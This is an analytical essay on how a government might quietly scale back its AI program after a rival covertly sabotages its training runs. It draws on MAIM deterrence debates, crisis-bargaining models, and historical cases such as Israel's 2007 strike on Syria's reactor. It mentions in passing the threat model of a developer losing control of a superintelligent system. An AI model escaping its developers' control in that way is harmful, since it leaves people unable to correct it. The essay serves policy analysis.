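# Face-saving compliance after unacknowledged sabotage of an AI program

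## Covert sabotage of AI programs and the concession nobody announces

Face-saving compliance is a policy change that a government makes under foreign pressure but explains differently at home. In one narrow version, a state secretly sabotages another's artificial intelligence (AI) program and never admits it, and the damaged state then cuts the program back and calls the cut voluntary or technical. This became a practical question in 2025, when three American authors argued that great powers would sabotage any rival that came close to dominance through AI. The debate since then has mostly been about whether such attacks would work. It has paid less attention to what the targeted state's leaders would do next, what they would tell their own public, and whether a cutback that nobody admits to could last.

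Suppose a government is backing the largest training run in its history, a months-long computation in which an AI model learns from data using many thousands of specialised chips. The run fails four times in one summer, and engineers never find a common cause. Officials suspect a rival state of sabotage, but the rival stays silent and no public evidence shows whether they are right. In the autumn the government announces, without mentioning the rival, that a "technical review" has found the project too large and badly designed, and that a smaller program will replace it.

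Outside observers could explain the announcement in several ways. The engineering may have been bad and the review honest. The rival may have done so much damage that the government can only manage a smaller program. Or the leaders may have been able to rebuild but decided against it because they expected more sabotage. Only the last case is a concession, because the leaders had a choice and gave way.

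The rival, if it did cause the failures, is the Coercer, the state that uses sabotage or threats to change another state's behavior. The state running the program is the Target. Covert sabotage is deliberate disruption of a program by a state that does not acknowledge its role. Deniability is that state's ability to disown the act because its role is unproven or unadmitted, and it comes in degrees. In a nominally covert action, a state denies the act despite public evidence that clearly points to its involvement. The denial persuades few people, but it may still be useful to both governments. A quiet concession is a real reduction in a program, made under pressure but never publicly described as a response to it. In the hypothetical, the smaller program is public but the reason for it is hidden.

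### Why a state might do this

The best-known account of the motive comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. It argues that a state that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, might develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even escape nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on a promise of peaceful use, so they would try to disable the project before it was finished.

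The proponents worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers and each generation builds the next. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that this could turn a lead of a few months into an unbridgeable one. They add a second motive for an attack, which even an ally of the leading state might share, that the developer could lose control of what it had built. They think an attack is feasible because frontier data centers are huge, hot and hard to bury, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

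MAIM's escalation ladder starts with espionage, since a state has to know what its rival is building, and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centers to broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. David Abecassis saw two uses for the ladder in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development. Each rung gives the Target a chance to back down, and the Coercer, which cannot know beforehand what will work, can try milder measures first. The hypothetical government backed down low on the ladder, before anything had happened that either side would have to explain in public.

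Either superpower could be the Coercer. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, assume for simplicity that the United States leads and China has the incentive to interfere. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, considers the reverse in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Stokes recommends that the US government run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks.

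*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, first models the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. Each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage and end up worse off than if both had held back. Mutual cooperation would have brought the highest economic growth. This explains why a first attack might happen, but a game with a single move cannot show what a Target does after the attack, which is where face-saving begins.

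The motive is also open to dispute. *Superpowers and AGI* treats the step from AGI to geopolitical power as uncertain because a state might fail to apply the technology to particular tasks at a reasonable cost. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a nuclear arsenal. States can keep nuclear command systems cut off from outside networks, and a disabling strike would probably leave dozens of warheads ready for launch. These are good reasons to doubt that a rival's AI lead would be fatal, but weaker reasons to doubt that sabotage will occur, because a frightened government acts on what it believes about the stakes.

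### Whether it matters who did it

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, and find most of them missing or doubtful for AI. One is clear attribution. A state under nuclear attack knows whom to strike back at, but an AI-assisted attack could imitate a third country's coding style and habits, making plausible deniability much easier to maintain. They also doubt that states could agree on red lines when AI improves by small steps, that a rival could see dangerous work from outside, and that threats to attack would be believable.

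Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the attribution objection wrongly judges MAIM by the standard of nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation. Because MAIM relies on preemption instead, the prospect of losing the project is supposed to deter even if nobody can identify the saboteur.

This is right about damage, since a sabotaged training run is ruined no matter who did it. It is less convincing where the aim is to change a government's policy. To comply, leaders must at least know that the failures were deliberate, which activity provoked them, and what would make them stop. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves write that early escalations can serve as a message that the Target has crossed a line. A failure that engineers blame on faulty chips doesn't serve as such a message. A Coercer that wants compliance must therefore make the demand clear to the Target's leaders while keeping it from the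 Target's public.

Abecassis also questions how much sabotage can achieve. Developers track training runs closely, so they are likely to notice interference and can return to an earlier saved version of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. AI hardware is more varied, and several organisations may operate it at different sites. He concludes that sabotage would probably delay a program without stopping it, and that delay alone is a poor deterrent for a state that thinks world dominance is at stake. In the policy exercises he had taken part in, players for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both programs continued more slowly. He had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in any exercise, though he calls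 this a limited sample.

If he is right, saving face becomes more important. Sabotage that only slows a program down has to work by influencing its leaders' decisions, and those leaders have careers to protect. Their feelings about humiliation would be irrelevant if sabotage could end the program by itself.

Fear of retaliation gives the Coercer its own reason to stay silent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they doubt that Chinese leaders would run that risk to stop an AI project. Stokes is less worried about lower levels of escalation. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, an article for the news site Futurism, Wilkins (2026) quotes a passage of Stokes's report in which a "laggard state" attacks the leader's AGI systems through physical infiltration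 or cyberattack. Stokes thinks that such cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The two positions are closer than they look, because a nuclear threat against attacks on power grids does not obviously cover a failed training run, particularly one that may have failed by accident. But Stokes's judgment is a tentative forecast, and no government has yet had to respond to such a case in public.

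Secrecy may also be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that as security officials grasp the danger of superintelligence, norms will become more accepting of efforts to disrupt it, and states will have little trouble justifying sabotage at home and abroad. A Coercer that felt justified would have less reason to hide its role, and the Target's leaders would find it somewhat harder to comply without losing face.

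### The price of being seen to yield

Capitulation cost is the support or authority a leader loses at home for being seen to yield to a foreign power. Wildeford and Delaney describe it without using the term. They write that an American government that acknowledged a Chinese sabotage threat and negotiated on that basis might look weak and be accused of "giving in to blackmail". That could block a settlement even if it was in the country's interest. They also note that anti-war feeling might instead push a government into a deal it ought to refuse. Capitulation cost therefore varies with public opinion and the circumstances, and for some leaders it could be small.

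Audience cost is the penalty a leader suffers, at home or abroad, for breaking a public threat or promise. It is easily confused with capitulation cost because one decision can bring on both. If the head of the hypothetical government had vowed on television to build the world's largest model, the smaller program would carry an audience cost even if no foreigner had been involved. A leader who had promised nothing could still incur a capitulation cost once the rival's role came out. Audience costs also matter afterwards, because a leader who has publicly accepted a limit would incur one by breaking it. Announcing only the results of a technical review carries no such risk, since it makes no promise.

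Whether either cost falls on the leader depends on what each government says. There are four combinations:

| | The Target says it is yielding to pressure | The Target gives another reason, or none |
|---|---|---|
| **The Coercer admits the sabotage** | Open coercion: the public knows about the attack and the retreat | Contradicted cover: the Target calls the cut technical while the Coercer claims credit for the attack |
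| **The Coercer denies it or stays silent** | One-sided disclosure: the Target blames a rival that accepts no responsibility | Double silence: the quiet concession in the hypothetical |

The rest of the argument depends on double silence, which is fragile because either government can end it by talking. If an official in the Coercer's capital boasts to a journalist, double silence becomes contradicted cover, and the Target's "technical review" becomes a failed cover story. A cover story is a public action or explanation that makes observers less likely to suspect a hidden cause. One-sided disclosure could make sense for a government that wanted foreign sympathy, or a treaty that bound both sides, even though the leader would accept the capitulation cost that silence would have spared.

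Open attacks on AI infrastructure have already taken place. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) describes how Iranian drones struck Amazon-owned data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, and how Iran's Revolutionary Guard then published a list of further American-owned targets. Iran was retaliating for a military campaign and wanted the world to know. A government that cut back its computing after such an attack could hardly claim that it did so for technical reasons.

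### What scaling back could mean

A state can scale back its AI program in several ways, which would differ in value to a Coercer. The mildest is delayed deployment, in which the developer finishes the model but holds back its release. The delay is immediately visible to the public but does little about the danger MAIM is meant to prevent, because the state can still use the model in private. Pausing a training run goes further, but Abecassis notes that developers can considerably improve a model's abilities after training, through further tuning and software that lets the model act on its own. Developers can therefore keep improving the last model while the next one is paused.

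A compute cap limits the number of chips or the amount of calculation that the program may use. Because chips are physical objects kept in buildings, this kind of limit best suits the verification measures that Hendrycks and Khoja mention, such as confirming where chips are and inspecting data centers with the help of AI. (Verification here means gathering evidence, by inspection or remote means, that a state is keeping to a limit.) The last option is to close a line of research, such as all work on fully automated AI research. Hendrycks has proposed that work as a trigger for sabotage, so ending it is presumably the concession a Coercer would want most. It is also very hard to see from outside, because Abecassis expects AI's contribution to AI research to rise smoothly, with no obvious threshold, and banning one use of a data center does not change how the building looks.

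All four allow quiet reversal, in which a state secretly resumes activity it had scaled back. A Target could restart a paused run from its last saved copy, and a closed research team could reassemble under another name. A "technical review" does not require a foreclosure guarantee, which is a step that goes beyond a promise by making the forbidden action very hard or impossible later.

MAIM advocates Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead to international verification, and they think wary rivals would be unlikely to accept voluntary halts without a robust way to detect and stop violations. Abecassis finds this plan circular, because states are supposed to win the right to inspect by threatening sabotage, but they need something like inspection to know when to carry out the threat. A Target that retreats under cover of a technical review does not solve this problem, since it has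 not acknowledged a dispute that inspectors could be invited to settle.

Neither MAIM's defenders nor the critics discussed above cite a state that has curbed an AI program after covert sabotage. Abecassis asks why, apart from export controls, threats and sabotage against AI progress were not already visible in 2025. The lack of cited cases may mean that nobody has tried sabotage, or that sabotage has happened and no government has yielded to it. A successful quiet concession would also leave no public record, so evidence on the question has to come largely from formal models, survey experiments and older weapons programs.

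Proponents of double silence argue that deniability makes a real cutback more likely, because leaders can call it a technical decision and avoid the political damage of appearing to capitulate. The political scientist Shuhei Kurizaki has put this reasoning into a formal model. Opponents argue that the same silence makes the cutback worth little, because a limit that nobody announced or inspected does nothing to solve the commitment problem, the difficulty of trusting a promise that its maker may later gain by breaking.

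## The case that denial lets a leader give way

A leader may be willing to accept a foreign demand on its merits but refuse it because of how accepting would look. Diplomats used secrecy to avoid this problem long before anyone considered sabotaging data centers. The clearest formal statement of the argument that secrecy helps leaders give way concerns private threats between governments.

### Kurizaki's crisis game

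For years, crisis bargaining theory gave leaders a reason to threaten in public. In James Fearon's 1994 model, a leader who threatens publicly and then backs down incurs an audience cost. Only a leader who is fairly willing to fight would run that risk, so a public threat gives the adversary evidence of resolve that a private one does not. Trager (2016), in *The Diplomacy of War and Peace*, notes that a public threat may also make it harder for the adversary to concede, because a concession then looks like backing down.

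Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, built a game around that drawback by giving both leaders a domestic audience. Play runs as follows:

1. The Coercer leaves matters as they are, makes a private threat, or makes a public one.
2. After a threat, the Target gives way or refuses.
3. If the Target refuses, the Coercer fights or backs down.

Each government knows how much it would suffer in a war but can only guess how much the other would, so the Target cannot be sure whether the threat is a bluff. A Coercer that backs down after a public threat incurs an audience cost, and a Target that gives way to one incurs a capitulation cost. A private threat carries neither cost because neither public knows about the demand.

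If the Target refuses a public threat, the Coercer has an extra reason to fight, since backing down would hurt its leader at home. The Target foresees this and takes the threat more seriously. But publicity also gives the Target more to lose by conceding, which it must weigh against the risk of war. After a private threat, the Target thinks a bluff more likely but has less to lose by conceding. Kurizaki shows that a private threat of limited credibility can therefore compel as well as a fully credible public one. In this model, secrecy conveys information poorly but works because it protects leaders at home when they capitulate to avoid the risk of an unwarranted war.

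Trager explains that, in the model, making a threat privately does not expose the Coercer as a bluffer, even though a determined Coercer could always go public. A private threat does not raise the Target's estimate that the Coercer will follow through, but it does not reduce it to zero either. A determined Coercer would usually prefer the concession to war, so it has its own reason to spare the other leader a public humiliation. There is also some evidence that governments believe what they hear in private. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) cites research on documents from the Berlin Crisis, in which private statements were often more credible to elites than public ones.

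Older work helps explain why publicity makes it so hard to yield. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to keep an adversary from doing something, from compellence, which aims to make it act. A government that refrains can say it never meant to act, but one that visibly stops or reverses course has a much harder time passing this off as its own idea. Barry O'Neill, a game theorist, drew on duelling to analyse public challenges in *Honor, Symbols, and War* (1999). A man challenged before witnesses lost honour by declining, however trivial the original quarrel.

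Demanding that a rival stop a training run already under way is compellence, although MAIM's proponents call their idea deterrence. Compellence normally leaves leaders without an excuse for giving way, but a "technical review" gives the Target's leaders one. If the Coercer never issues a public challenge, they also avoid being seen to back down from it.

### Two quiet settlements

Kurizaki illustrates the argument with the Alaska boundary dispute. The United States and Canada disagreed about how far inland the Alaskan coastal strip ran, and the question became urgent when the Klondike gold rush made access to the sea valuable. Britain still controlled Canada's foreign policy and had many concerns besides Canada. In 1903 Britain and the United States agreed to put the matter to a tribunal of six jurists: three Americans, two Canadians, and Lord Alverstone, the Lord Chief Justice of England.

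President Theodore Roosevelt had already sent troops to southern Alaska as quietly as possible. In the summer of 1903 he let British ministers know, through private letters and visitors, that if the tribunal failed to agree he would ask Congress for authority to draw the line himself. He made no such threat to the British public. That October Alverstone voted with the Americans, and the tribunal settled most of the disputed line in their favor. The British government could present the result as a judicial ruling.

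The case fits the model, with two reservations. First, the Canadian members refused to sign the award, and many Canadians believed that Alverstone had voted for diplomatic reasons, so the judicial explanation worked badly with the public that had lost something. Second, only the threat was secret. The concession was a published award that fixed a border on a map, and anyone could see whether both sides respected it. When a government shrinks an AI program after an internal review, its rival has much less evidence with which to check the concession.

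The second settlement concerned a base that the Soviets were building at Cienfuegos, Cuba, to service their submarines. American officials discovered it in September 1970, and President Richard Nixon decided against a public confrontation, according to Wu's *Bargaining in Public* (2017). Some news of the base reached the press, but officials were soon told not to confirm reports or raise the subject in outside meetings, and Henry Kissinger kept playing it down. The two governments reached an agreement. Wu uses the episode to argue that leaders choose how much publicity a threat receives, whereas much earlier theory treated publicity as fixed by the type of regime.

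Cienfuegos is useful because the Soviet Union still had something to give up when the quiet pressure began. But neither case shows that a louder demand would have failed. The United States was a formidable opponent in both, so London or Moscow might have settled anyway.

### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

Silence by the Coercer protects the Target's leaders only if the Target also keeps quiet. Victims of attacks often do, and Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars* (2018) explains why. In the book's most striking case, recounted by Winter-Levy (2019) in *Keeping the Adversary’s Secrets Secret*, American intelligence had concluded by early 1952 that as many as 30,000 Russians were physically involved in the Korean War, flying more than 150 aircraft in daily combat. Soviet records credit these crews with downing 1,097 enemy aircraft, according to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret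 Wars* (2020). The US government knew that a nuclear-armed rival was killing its airmen and kept this from the American public for decades.

Carson's explanation is that secrecy helps both sides control escalation. Hawks at home can force a leader to answer a provocation more violently than the leader thinks wise, but they cannot demand an answer to something they have not heard of. Governments also tend to assume the worst about each other, so they need ways to show restraint. A state that intervenes in secret shows that it cares enough to act but is holding back from an open provocation, and an adversary that plays along shows similar restraint. Carson calls this collusion, although the two sides rarely arrange it. *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), his earlier article on Korea, set out the same idea, treating secrecy as a way to create sustainable limits in war.

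The word "face" comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theatre. Performers keep up appearances in front of the audience and drop them backstage, and even rivals cooperate to prevent a scene. In Carson's version, the audience is the domestic public. This helps explain why denying a nominally covert action can be useful even when few people believe the denial. Public knowledge of an act differs from official acknowledgment. According to Winter-Levy, for example, an act that a state refuses to admit cannot count as evidence of the state practice that forms customary international law. A leader might likewise tolerate widespread suspicion of sabotage as long as no government has officially acknowledged the sabotage and obliged him to respond.

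Carson's theory correctly accounts for both the outcome and the process of 12 of the 16 interventions in his own case studies. But Dan Reiter, one of the reviewers in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, asks why denial matters so much when everyone knows what is going on, and thinks the deeper psychology remains unexplained. Winter-Levy adds that commercial satellites, smartphones and private investigators now expose covert action more often. The theory also explains why governments refrain from escalating, which is different from making quiet concessions. In Korea, for example, the United States kept Soviet involvement secret but went on fighting the war.

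Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017), in *Covert Communication*, studied Soviet and American covert interventions in Angola and Afghanistan and found that an act can carry a message even when nobody admits to it. Rival governments noticed the secret aid programs and drew conclusions about the sponsor's resolve, because the sponsor had already sunk costs into the program, accepted the risk that the other side would escalate in return, and exposed itself to political trouble at home.

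That partly answers the worry that sabotage is too obscure to influence anyone. But arms shipments to a guerrilla army are easier to recognise as deliberate than a run of computer failures, so a Coercer would probably have to add a private message. The combination would be close to Kurizaki's private threat, with the sabotage serving as a demonstration.

### Inconspicuous compliance

Troitskiy (2026), in *Tacit Coercion and Its Dilemmas*, applies this kind of reasoning to sabotage. He defines tacit coercion as covert, plausibly deniable attacks below the threshold of war that signal to an adversary that it should discreetly change its behavior. It depends on ambiguity and an implied risk that worse may follow, whereas ordinary deterrence depends on clear red lines and explicit threats. His Russian examples include the sabotage of undersea cables in the Baltic and covert cyber operations.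 Such attacks let Moscow convey its displeasure without provoking a direct conflict, and they let the victim give way quietly, which he calls "inconspicuous compliance". The government in the hypothetical, which decided in the autumn that its AI program was too large, would be a good example of such compliance.

The sabotage is much easier to document than the compliance. A European government that dropped a policy after losing a cable would have no reason to mention the connection, and an investigator would struggle to tell its decision from an ordinary change of mind.

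Troitskiy does not recommend the arrangement. Western officials may play down an incident in public while privately recognising the pattern, which avoids a crisis each time. But he warns that if governments rely too heavily on ambiguity and quiet ways to back down, they risk normalising attacks below the threshold of war and encouraging more of them. The damage may also spread beyond the two states involved, since other governments can see that cables are broken and nobody is punished.

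Secrets also come out, and the public may object to the secrecy itself. A Tufts University event report on negotiation describes how domestic audiences can feel blindsided when secrecy lasts too long and reject the eventual deal. In the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Jessica Weeks argues that when a democracy intervenes abroad in secret, voters who might have supported the intervention may still punish the leader for evading checks and balances. A leader who concealed an act of sabotage and then yielded to it could face both complaints.

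A model by Gyarmathy and Lukyanov suggests that a leaked message can have permanent effects. Members of two groups meet in turn. Some groups always choose conflict, while the rest prefer peace if they trust the other side. One side can pay to send a private reassurance, which makes conflict less likely to begin but doesn't affect how long it lasts. If there is even a small chance that a message becomes public, a record forms that everyone afterwards can see. A leaked success can then lead to permanent peace, and a leaked failure to permanent distrust. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov prefer private channels unless the public can be relied on to forgive after one leaked success. Their model covers reassurances rather than threats, so it applies only loosely here, but a Target's leader would have similar reasons to worry about the first newspaper story.

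### A condition for yielding

A small calculation makes the argument easier to test. Both the formula and its numbers are invented for illustration and come from none of the authors named here. Suppose that a leader who yields gives up something of value V. With probability q the domestic audience blames foreign pressure, and the leader then pays a capitulation cost a. A leader who resists keeps the program but faces further punishment with probability p, at a cost c. The leader yields if

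V + q·a < p·c

Let V be 40, a be 30 and c be 100.

| Situation | q | p | Expected loss from yielding | Expected loss from resisting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees the pressure | 1 | 0.5 | 70 | 50 | Resist |
| Denial hides the pressure | 0.2 | 0.5 | 46 | 50 | Yield |
| Denial also weakens the threat | 0.2 | 0.45 | 46 | 45 | Resist |

The case for deniability rests on comparing the first two rows. The program's value and the danger are the same in both, but the leader changes course because the public is less likely to see a surrender. With these numbers, the leader yields once q falls below one third. How far denial can lower q depends on whether people believe the official explanation. Survey experiments give some idea of the size of a.

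The formula also reproduces the trade-off in Kurizaki's game. The Target yields only when p is above 0.7 if the audience is certain to attribute the concession to pressure, but any p above 0.4 is enough if the audience is certain not to. A private threat that the Target half believes can therefore succeed where an equally believable public threat fails.

In the last row, denial has made the threat slightly less believable, and the leader resists again. This could happen because a Coercer that never admitted the first attack has made no public commitment to a second. The Target's engineers may also persuade their superiors that the failures were accidents. But denial could just as well raise p, since a state that expects no retaliation can repeat its sabotage at little risk. The theory does not determine which effect is larger.

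I chose numbers close to the tipping point, so small changes can affect the leader's choice. The warnings above suggest two such changes. If the leader thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the sabotage will continue even after the cutback, the expected loss from yielding rises from 46 to 51, and resistance becomes the better choice. A Coercer that keeps attacking because the method is cheap, as Troitskiy fears, would therefore remove the leader's reason to comply. If concealment angers the public enough to raise *a* from 30 to 50, both sides of the second row equal 50.

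Deniability also matters only for programs of middling value. With p at 0.5, a leader who values the program at less than 20 yields even in public, and one who values it at more than 50 resists even in complete secrecy. This is a problem for MAIM, because a government that shared its proponents' view of superintelligence would value the program so highly that saving face would hardly affect its decision. The argument is more plausible for limited concessions, such as a delay or a cap on computing power, than for giving up the race.

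### Israel's strike on Syria's reactor

In September 2007 Israel destroyed a nuclear reactor in Syria with an airstrike, which it did not officially admit for more than ten years. An airstrike is very different from covert sabotage, but Israel kept quiet largely to spare Syria's leader a public humiliation, and much of the planning is now known.

Israeli intelligence began receiving reports of a suspicious building in the desert near Deir ez-Zor late in 2006, according to Ynetnews' *Israel confirms attacking Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007*. About ten photographs from inside showed North Korean workers and what looked like a copy of North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert wanted to destroy the reactor before it began operating, because an attack after that could spread radiation into the Euphrates. He asked the United States to carry out the attack. President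 George W. Bush preferred diplomacy, partly because American intelligence had found no other parts of a weapons program. When Bush said he would have to tell Congress where the intelligence came from, Olmert refused to let him. Bush eventually promised that the United States would keep silent about an Israeli attack.

Israeli officials feared above all that Syria would retaliate and start a war, and the army quietly trained for one that summer. They judged that President Bashar Assad would want to keep the attack quiet, because he had broken his obligation to report the reactor to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and an Israeli success would humiliate him. If Israel did not boast, he could deny that anything important had happened and would feel less need to hit back. The security services all favored what they called a "low-signature" operation, and Foreign Minister Tzipi Livni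 strongly supported it.

Shortly after midnight on September 6, eight Israeli jets dropped 24 tons of munitions on the building. Olmert telephoned Bush and told him that "something that existed doesn't exist anymore". Syria's official news agency announced that Israeli aircraft had entered the country's airspace, dropped munitions on empty desert and flown off after air defenses confronted them. A few weeks later Assad told the BBC that Israel had hit an unused military building and that Syria reserved the right to retaliate, though he suggested that retaliation need not mean a bomb for a bomb. His ambassador to the United Nations insisted that Israel had bombed nothing in Syria. The accounts contradict one another, but Syria did not admit in any of them to a loss that demanded a response.

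Assad also got rid of the evidence. Spector and Cohen report in *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor* that Syria razed what was left of the site, apparently with North Korean help, and put up a new building within weeks. No Arab government commented on the raid, and only North Korea condemned it. In 1981, by contrast, Prime Minister Menachem Begin held a press conference two days after Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor, took full responsibility, and promised that future governments would act the same way. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned that attack, and Washington suspended a delivery of fighter aircraft for two months.

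Israel's silence was never complete. Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, said on television that he had known of the attack, and after a month the military censor let the press report that Israel had struck something in Syria. On April 24, 2008, the CIA released a video and a detailed briefing identifying the target as a reactor. Syria still did not retaliate, and other governments still said almost nothing. This gives some support to the view that official acknowledgment matters more than public knowledge, because Israel's own government had confirmed nothing.

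Israel formally admitted the raid on March 21, 2018. The military said it had withheld the information in 2007 because it was preparing for Syrian retaliation, according to DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007* (2018). Its chief of staff presented the raid as a message to Israel's enemies. It is unclear why Israel chose that moment, though Olmert had a memoir coming out and the government may have wanted to warn Iran. By then Syria had been in a civil war for seven years, and a late humiliation was a minor problem for Assad.

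Israel's silence probably made it easier for Assad not to retaliate, as the Israeli planners had expected, but he had other reasons for restraint. Retaliation would have drawn attention to a reactor that he was hiding from inspectors, and Israel had the stronger air force. Iraq did not strike back in 1981 either, despite Begin's press conference, although it was then busy fighting Iran. One case with so many other explanations cannot show that silence was decisive.

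A more serious objection is that the silence won no concession. The bombs had already destroyed the reactor, so Assad had nothing left to give up and only had to decide whether to retaliate. In the yielding condition, V is something the leader still has and could keep. Syria did not build another reactor, which could count as a quiet concession, but it is hard to tell whether it chose to stop or was unable to continue. Syria had needed North Korean help with the first reactor, Israel had shown that it could find and destroy such a site, and civil war followed within four years.

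Sabotage of an AI program would usually leave the Target with more to decide than Assad had, since Israel needed him only to do nothing. The chips, the engineers and the saved copies of the model can all survive a failed training run, and work will resume unless the government stops it. A Coercer that has only delayed the program therefore needs the Target's leaders to cut it back themselves, and to keep it that way after the immediate danger has passed.

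## The case that a quiet concession will be quietly undone

Critics of double silence can accept nearly everything in Kurizaki's model and still doubt that a quiet cutback will last. A leader is probably more willing to cut back if he can call it a technical decision. But he has promised nothing, may have kept most of what he needs to start again, and faces a Coercer that cannot complain in public. Once the sabotage stops, he has less reason to hold back and still has his original reasons for wanting the AI model.

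### Tied hands and sunk costs

The objection starts from the distinction that *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) draws between tying hands and sinking costs. A leader ties his hands by exposing himself to a penalty if he later breaks his word, such as an audience cost. He sinks costs by spending money at the outset, for example to mobilise troops, that he cannot recover whatever he does next. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war.

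Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clearing up a confusion between commitment and signaling. Tying hands changes what a leader will want to do later. Observers can learn something about a leader from a sunk cost, but it gives him no new reason to behave well later. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, quotes Fearon's definition of sunk-cost signals, which "do not affect the relative value of fighting versus acquiescing".

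The government that announced a "technical review" made no promise to stop, so it would break no promise by restarting, and it could even present the restart as the review's successful result. The government did lose money on the failed training runs, but the saboteur imposed that loss, so it is not evidence of the government's intentions.

Quek argues that Fearon's two methods are half of a larger set. Costs differ in when a leader pays them and in whether the payment depends on what he does later, which gives four combinations. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs come at the start, but the leader can offset them by keeping his word. The AI examples below are not Quek's:

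| Type of cost | When the Target pays | Example in an AI cutback | Effect on a later restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Penalties for canceling supply contracts | None |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of an idle data center | None, or some pressure to put the site to use |
| Tied hands | Later, if it restarts | Anger of a public that heard a pledge | Discourages it |
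| Reducible | Now, but recoverable | A deposit that a third party returns after years of compliance | Discourages it |

A technical review may well involve contract penalties and upkeep, but neither makes a restart less attractive. A deposit forfeited on a restart would. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs like this were the only type that improved credibility even when they were low. The problem for the Coercer is that whoever held the deposit would have to know what it was for.

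### An accusation the Coercer cannot make

Suppose that two years after the review, satellite images show the old site running at full power. If the Target had made a public pledge, the Coercer could publish the images beside it and ask other governments to join in sanctions. If both sides had stayed silent, the Coercer could still publish the images, but it would have no public promise to compare them with. To claim that the Target owed it restraint, the Coercer would have to explain when and why the Target agreed, and an honest explanation would reveal that the Coercer had been wrecking the Target's training runs and had privately offered to stop.

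That admission would invite the retaliation that the Coercer kept silent to avoid. It could also backfire, because the Target's leader, just accused of surrendering by a rival, would have a strong reason to prove otherwise by publicly building the largest model he can.

Evidence of a restart is a smaller problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that electricity data is generally less sensitive than other intelligence, so governments can share it more easily. The Coercer might be able to reveal a restart without exposing its spies. But high electricity use proves a breach only if the Target had accepted a limit.

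The Coercer can still repeat its demand in private or sabotage the program again. Both options rely on its own strength, whereas a public pledge would let other governments help punish a violation.

### A condition for resuming

Another small calculation shows what the missing pledge is worth. As with the yielding condition, the formula and numbers are invented for illustration. Let G be the gain from resuming, d the chance that the Coercer detects the restart in time to respond, S the punishment that follows, and b the cost of breaking a public word. The Target resumes if

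G > d·S + b

Let G be 40 and S be 100.

| Situation | d | b | Expected loss from resuming | Gain from resuming | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | 0.3 | 20 | 50 | 40 | Stay stopped |
| Silent concession | 0.3 | 0 | 30 | 40 | Resume |
| Silent concession, better detection | 0.45 | 0 | 45 | 40 | Stay stopped |

A Target that has pledged to stop will stay stopped if the Coercer has at least a 20 percent chance of catching it restarting. Without a pledge, that chance must be at least 40 percent. Silence may also weaken the punishment. If the Coercer has no allies to call on and S falls to 80, even a 45 percent chance of detection is too low to keep the Target from restarting.

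In the earlier example, a leader who valued the program at 40 refused to give way in public but yielded once denial hid the pressure. He would therefore reject a public pledge, which would have lasted, and instead make a silent cut that he later reverses. With these numbers, a Coercer must improve detection to get a concession the leader will both accept and keep.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, analyzes a related problem, an open pause between two rival AI powers. In the paper's example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, an undetected secret advance at 3.2, and a return to open racing at 1.0. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if it goes undetected, and detection lowers the cheater's payoff by 2.2. This is the calculation above with b at zero, so a detection chance of 0.7 divided by 2.2, or about 32 percent, is just enough to deter cheating.

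That is encouraging for a quiet concession, since the Coercer does not need near-certainty of catching a restart. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time, a high chance if the prize is superintelligence. The values are illustrative, and Gan writes that some of them are not based on evidence.

In Gan's game, a country that catches its rival cheating punishes it by ending its own pause. The Coercer in a quiet concession never paused, so it can't do this. It would have to sabotage the Target again or do something worse, and the Target may have spent the months since the concession improving its security.

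### Why the temptation grows

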